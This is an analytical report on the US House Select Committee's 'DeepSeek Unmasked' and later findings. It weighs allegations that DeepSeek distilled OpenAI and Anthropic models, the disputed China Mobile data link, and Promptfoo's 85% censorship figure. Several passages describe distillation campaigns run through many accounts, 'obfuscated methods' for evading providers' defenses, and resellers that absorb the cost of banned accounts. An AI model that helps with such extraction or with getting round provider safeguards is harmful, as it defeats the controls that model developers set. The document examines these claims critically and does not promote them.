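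DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba released the model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning traces. After DeepSeek trained it with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 2025 contest, which took place after Alibaba released the model, DeepSeek's version solved 18.1% and Alibaba's solved 4.6%.

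The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce better reasoning without traces from OpenAI. It does not show how DeepSeek made R1, which solves nearly 80% of the 2024 AIME problems. It also doesn't rule out help from GPT-4's ordinary answers, which were widespread on the web by August 2024. Elsewhere in the supplement, DeepSeek reports that its early attempts at reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters "consistently failed" to improve AIME scores. Qwen2-Math's specialized training may explain why it did better, but the method doesn't work on every small model.

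Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports two outside views on the accusation. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's rebuttal about as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not be completely sure that R1 was trained without OpenAI examples. But the results of other labs' attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's method suggested to him that it was probably good enough without them.

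These judgments remove one argument that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models. In early 2025 many people suspected DeepSeek because they could not see how else a little-known company had caught up so quickly. There is now a published method that others have used successfully. But a company with a working method could still train partly on another company's model outputs, and DeepSeek's own results show how effective training on a stronger model's outputs can be. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems after DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it, while a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6%. R1 is about twenty times larger than those models, so the comparison doesn't directly show how much R1 itself would gain from OpenAI's outputs, but DeepSeek knew that a stronger model's outputs were useful for training.

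DeepSeek's answers do not rule out two of OpenAI's claims. DeepSeek described what went into its training data, but that does not settle whether employees extracted reasoning outputs from OpenAI's models for some other use, such as study or comparison. DeepSeek also does not deny in the supplement that it used OpenAI's models for grading and filtering. The supplement names V3 as the judge for some of the reasoning data. But for the two reward models that scored R1's helpfulness and harmlessness, it states only that they were trained on ranked responses "generated by models", without identifying those models or who ranked the responses. R1 also reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, and the supplement does not trace where that data came from.

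The supplement puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 hours on H800 chips at $2 an hour. That figure is for computing time and would leave out whatever DeepSeek spent on access to other companies' models. DeepSeek's low reported costs are therefore compatible with the copying allegation, although Burnham argued in FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that the allegation contradicted them.

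### Looking for copying in the outputs

Outsiders can look for signs of OpenAI's models in R1's public traces, but they can't repeat OpenAI's comparison because OpenAI hides its own models' raw traces. They can only compare R1's text with the answers that OpenAI's models show to users.

In March 2025, the text-detection company Copyleaks tested R1 with classifiers it had trained to recognize the writing style of several models. The classifiers attributed about 74% of R1's sample texts to OpenAI. But they attributed almost none of the texts from Microsoft's phi-4 to OpenAI, although Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on synthetic text and describes GPT-4 as its teacher model. The classifiers are therefore not a reliable test for distillation. A match in style also cannot show whether DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs or R1 picked up the style from the web pages that DeepSeek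 admitted using.

Another clue is that some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's reasoning text, from which a model learns clusters of words that often occur together. He doubts this would happen unless developers had obtained the reasoning directly. This is an expert's explanation of a known quirk, and it concerns Claude and newer models rather than OpenAI and R1. Burnham says some developers accused DeepSeek of copying Google's Gemini after it updated R1 in mid-2025. A change of style between versions would be harder to attribute to old web pages, but Burnham gives no measurements.

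### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI sent the Committee a second memo on February 12, 2026. According to a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defenses. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports a more guarded passage, in which OpenAI claimed that Chinese companies and university labs were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors. As in 2025, OpenAI described what the material would be useful for. Burnham called the memo "new evidence", but the items he listed are further allegations, mostly about DeepSeek's conduct after R1.

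Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, or less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers using data attached to the accounts' requests.

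Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to write out reasoning and to grade answers for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had described the same two practices a year earlier. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. If so, this supports the Committee's separate finding that DeepSeek builds censorship into its models.

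Anthropic's account shares some of the weaknesses of OpenAI's. Anthropic is a competitor too, it published no logs, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. It gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and did not connect that activity to R1.

The US government has since adopted the accusation. In April 2026 the State Department sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the issue abroad. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Anthropic's February post named the same three labs, which suggests that the department relied on Anthropic at least in part.

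A joint advisory issued on September 8, 2026 by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may be more useful. The agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. That was just before R1 came out, so the advisory covers a period in which copying could have contributed to it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted. If the agencies got their information from the American companies' logs, though, the advisory is not independent evidence.

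A Reuters story carried by WDEZ reports that Anthropic again accused DeepSeek that September, as one of seven Chinese labs it named, and attributed the largest campaign to Alibaba. In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relayed reports that DeepSeek had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These accusations make it more believable that DeepSeek was doing something similar in 2024, but they are not evidence about R1.

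### How much distillation contributes

In their advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Researchers who train models are more sceptical. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

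Lambert thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were probably the work of a small team and would have a "negligible" effect on its next model. He thought the other two labs' exchanges mattered more. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the two labs had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, by comparison, was about 20 billion tokens. Even so, he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' abilities.

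His main reason is that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a developer can't substitute text from Claude or ChatGPT, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. Copied examples are useful earlier, to get a model started on a new kind of task. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that such examples give a model an efficient start in reasoning, but thinks distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and losing it would not hold the labs back much.

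These estimates are informed opinions, because nobody has trained a large Chinese model both with and without American outputs and compared the results. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much they helped, as Lambert says. The 150,000 exchanges are about a fifth as many as the 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, but DeepSeek used only a few thousand examples to start R1's reasoning training. A small set of good reasoning traces at that stage could have helped a great deal.

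Lambert and Beren were also writing about the models of 2026. Lambert believes that distillation contributed more in the past, before labs used so much computing power for reinforcement learning. R1 dates from the beginning of that change, so his low estimate for DeepSeek's later models doesn't necessarily apply to R1.

The effect probably also differs between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs, which include DeepSeek, more than large technology companies with their own data.

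## What the report added to earlier work

OpenAI's letter was one of the few pieces of evidence that the House Select Committee on the CCP gathered itself for "DeepSeek Unmasked". Of the report's 43 endnotes, two cite Chinese corporate filings and one cites OpenAI's letter, all of which the Committee holds on file. A fourth cites Nvidia's financial filings, which the Committee used to compile its chart of sales by country. The other 39 cite material that was already public, such as news stories, company blogs, laws and official notices. The Committee also met privately with industry leaders, but it gave no names or dates.

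Most of the report's evidence comes from other organizations. The Committee relied on two security firms, Feroot and NowSecure, for its evidence on data. Its evidence on censorship came from Wired magazine and Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models. Its chip count came from SemiAnalysis. The Committee also credited Graphika, which studies online influence campaigns, with research showing that accounts affiliated with China promoted R1 on social media. That claim appears only in the executive summary and has no endnote.

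| Subject | Evidence | Who gathered it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Chinese corporate filings | The Committee | Not given |
| Copying | OpenAI's letter | The Committee | Not given |
| Copying | Meetings with industry leaders | The Committee | Not given |
| Chip sales | Chart of Nvidia's sales by country | The Committee, from public filings | Not given |
| Data | Code linking the login page to China Mobile | Feroot | February 5, 2025 |
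| Data | Flaws in the iPhone app | NowSecure | February 6, 2025 |
| Censorship | Test of 1,360 prompts | Promptfoo | January 28, 2025 |
| Censorship | Account of how the filtering works | Wired | January 31, 2025 |
| Chips | Estimate of 60,000 chips | SemiAnalysis | January 31, 2025 |
| Social media | Promotion of R1 by accounts affiliated with China | Graphika | Not given |

All the dated items appeared within three weeks of R1's release. The Committee had two more months to check them but described no tests of its own. It mentioned "side-by-side tests" of DeepSeek against ChatGPT and Claude without saying who ran them, and took the exhibit in that section from Wired.

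The analysis of corporate filings is the most original part of the report. According to the filings, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en owns 99% of DeepSeek. The Committee traced Liang's majority stake in the partnership and his control of affiliated companies, and diagrammed the structure in an appendix. This is good evidence that Liang controls DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that the Chinese state owns any of it. As evidence of links to the state, the Committee cited DeepSeek's location in a subsidized technology corridor in Hangzhou and its ties with state-linked hardware distributors and a government-backed laboratory.

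Most of the details about DeepSeek's money and hardware for which CyberScoop credited the Committee were already public. The endnote for the $420 million cites a Chinese newspaper story from July 2024, whose headline reports an initial investment of 3 billion yuan. (The Chinese headline names High-Flyer, but the Committee's translation names a different fund, Ubiquant.) The same endnote cites a technical paper from August 2024 on the supercomputer with 10,000 A100s. Few American readers would have found the newspaper story, so the report was useful in bringing it to their attention.

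The report's main contribution was to publish, in April 2025, a written statement from OpenAI about what DeepSeek's employees had done, which gave outsiders specific claims to examine. In late January, OpenAI had still been looking into whether DeepSeek had used its models. The Committee also opened an inquiry into Nvidia the day it published the report, and the company documents it later obtained are better evidence than most of what the report contains.

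"DeepSeek Unmasked" is built on other people's work. Such a report can still be useful, but its readers depend on the Committee to repeat that work accurately, and the Committee was more accurate in some places than in others.

### The link to China Mobile

DeepSeek's privacy policy shows that user data goes to China. The Committee relied on the Associated Press's account of research by Feroot for the more alarming claim that the data goes through China Mobile. *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reports that Feroot found heavily disguised code in the login page of DeepSeek's website. The code appeared to collect details about the user's device and contained links to China Mobile's systems for checking identity.

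The AP asked two academic security experts, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at Calgary, to check the finding. They confirmed that the links were there. But neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. They couldn't rule out that it happened for some users, and Reardon thought it likely that the code ran for certain users or login methods. The code may be there only to let China Mobile's customers sign in by phone number, in which case it would rarely affect Americans.

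The Committee's caveat that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed" is therefore too weak. It implies that some data was known to reach China Mobile and only the amount was uncertain, but the researchers had not observed any doing so. In the next paragraph, the Committee omitted this caveat and wrote that DeepSeek, by relying on China Mobile, "ensures" that networks under Beijing's control hold and carry Americans' data.

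The Committee also headed the section "DeepSeek App Funnels Americans' Data to China", although the researchers had analyzed only the website. NowSecure did test the iPhone app, but the Committee cited it on what the app collects, not on any link to China Mobile. People who run R1 on their own machines never load the website's login page.

Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) kept the attribution to Feroot. CyberScoop quoted the Committee's word "unconfirmed", but also stated as fact, without attribution, that DeepSeek sends user data to China Mobile.

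### Where the 85% comes from

The censorship figure comes from *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a blog post by Promptfoo's chief executive, Ian Webster. Webster wrote some questions on subjects that the CCP considers sensitive and used AI to generate more, until he had 1,360 prompts, about 20 on each subject. He sent them to R1 through OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models. R1 often skipped its usual reasoning trace and produced a patriotic statement. Webster counted every reply without reasoning as censored. These made up 1,156 of the replies, or exactly 85%, so the Republican press release was wrong to say "more than 85%" even for these prompts.

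The 85% figure depends heavily on which prompts Webster chose. One example is a request for help getting around media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, which few users would make. Webster added that the 15% of prompts R1 did answer were mostly not specific enough to China. The figure would have been lower with more of these prompts and close to 100% without them.

Webster's test also differs from the Committee's description of it. The Committee wrote that the chatbot "alters or suppresses" its responses, but Webster counted only canned replies, so he would have treated a slanted answer that included reasoning as uncensored. He also didn't test DeepSeek's own chatbot, which has an extra filter that can remove answers.

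Counting replies that contain no reasoning seems to be a sound way to find refusals. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and found that the reasoning stopped immediately in 96% of refusals. But R1's behavior varies from one attempt to the next. Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, a repost of a spot check by the technology site Ars Technica, describes a prompt about China's military security that drew a canned refusal for Promptfoo but a detailed answer for the reporter.

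Later studies confirmed that DeepSeek's models censor, but their figures vary widely because they measured different things. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that only 12 topics, or 1.9% of the set, led to an outright block, with either an error message or an empty reply. DeepSeek answered prompts about some kinds of incident that Chinese social media suppress. The study also measured subtler suppression, which mostly affected criticism of China's leaders and calls for collective action. Webster's prompts included many requests of this kind, which helps explain his high figure.

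*R1dacted* (2025) supports the Committee's claim that DeepSeek built bias into the model itself. Its researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to V3, the earlier model, which refused about 13%. This suggests that most of the censorship came from R1's own training. The comparison is somewhat skewed against R1, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 refused, and almost any other model would have refused fewer of them.

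In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models. The absolute rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. The evaluation was independent of Promptfoo, but it was still tied to Washington's rivalry with Beijing. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates".

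Other tests also show a difference between languages. In a later NIST evaluation, whose scores aren't comparable with the first, an updated version of R1 agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) discusses a SpeechMap.ai test that put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish. It concludes that such models lean further towards the state's view in Chinese. Americans who use DeepSeek in English probably see less propaganda than Chinese speakers do, a distinction the Committee did not make.

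### How claims changed in the retelling

The Committee's two press releases of April 16, one Republican and one Democratic, differed over copying and the 85% but shared other errors. "DeepSeek Unmasked" describes the technology corridor where DeepSeek operates as a government initiative guided by "Xi Jinping Thought". Both releases instead described DeepSeek's owner as "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought". They said that user data goes to the Chinese Communist Party, while the report found that it goes to China. They also said that DeepSeek was reportedly "developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips", but SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips DeepSeek could use, not how many it needed to build R1. Both misspelled Liang Wenfeng's name as "Lian Wenfang".

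Nine days later, along with its claim about shell companies, the Committee's weekly recap said that DeepSeek operated with links to the Chinese military and that military research institutes had used its tools to generate code. Neither military claim is in the report. The closest material there is China Mobile's designation as a military company and some research by a man who taught Liang. Reporting published since then may support a military connection, but the recap presented it as something the Committee had already found.

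By January 2026, the doubt about China Mobile was also gone. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar wrote that the 2025 report had "detailed" how DeepSeek "routes Americans' data back to the PRC" through infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company.

News outlets made similar changes. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that House investigators had "discovered" DeepSeek's tens of thousands of chips, a number they had read in a SemiAnalysis article. Taipei Times took Promptfoo's figure from the Committee, the Indian news agency ANI took it from Taipei Times, and *The Tribune* in India published ANI's story as *US House Committee finds 85% of DeepSeek AI chatbot replies filtered*. By then, the coverage no longer mentioned Promptfoo or the sensitive prompts behind the figure.

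The report begins with a quotation from an unnamed "U.S. AI Executive", who said that some in the industry claimed an 18-month American lead in AI, but that "it's closer to three months". The Committee did not identify the executive's company, date the remark or explain how anyone had measured the lead. American AI companies can benefit when Congress believes the lead is small, because this strengthens the case for government support and for restrictions on their Chinese competitors. HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* nevertheless presented the estimate as the report's own "key assessment".

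The three-month estimate had some basis in early 2025, because R1 had come out about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But broader measurements give a longer gap. In his testimony to the Committee, Mahmood cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. NIST put DeepSeek's V4, a model from 2026, about eight months behind. The gap can be smaller in particular fields. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee describes a Chinese model that matched the hacking ability of an American one from five months earlier.

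### Corroboration and the Committee's later reports

In his April 2026 testimony, Mahmood cited press articles as independent corroboration of the copying finding, but they relied on OpenAI's own inquiry and a White House official's opinion. He also pointed out that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. Anyone could observe this without relying on OpenAI, but V3 could have learned it from chatbot answers on the web. Mahmood then cited DeepSeek's paper for the claim that its researchers had probably used "a few accounts" to create a few thousand samples. The Committee had said "dozens of accounts", and DeepSeek says its own experimental model wrote those samples.

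The Committee published its next major report on AI, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), on the day he testified. It covers chipmaking equipment, smuggling and cloud computing as well as copying. Most of what it adds about DeepSeek comes from OpenAI's second memo, Anthropic's disclosures and press reports on the company's use of banned Blackwell chips. It also quotes OpenAI's 2025 letter, citing "DeepSeek Unmasked" as the source.

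The Committee did some original research on companies that resell access to American AI models in China. One of them, CloseAI, advertises its service for distillation and includes the cost of banned accounts in its prices. This helps explain how a Chinese lab could keep using American models after being blocked. The Committee named Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu among CloseAI's customers, but not DeepSeek.

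The 2026 report is more careful than the 2025 report in some places. Its introduction says that the earlier investigation "revealed" copying, but its finding again uses "highly likely" and replaces "unlawful" with "adversarial or unauthorized". The Committee conceded that existing law "does not always reach cleanly" some of the conduct it describes as stealing. It named two statutes that might apply, the Economic Espionage Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and asked Congress to define this kind of distillation as a controlled transfer of technology. It also described the Singapore case as a diversion of servers to China, whereas in 2025 it had named DeepSeek as the destination.

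The joint report came out on November 20, 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes it as an investigation of how American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models. Smalley writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that the report focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. This time the two committees gathered much more evidence themselves, obtaining company documents and internal evaluations and holding classified briefings. They also wrote a classified annex.

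That evidence mainly concerns the American companies. In the foreword's example involving DeepSeek, an attacker broke into South Korean banks in September and October 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite public reports for this account. The break-ins are evidence of what an attacker can do with DeepSeek's technology, but not of how DeepSeek built R1.
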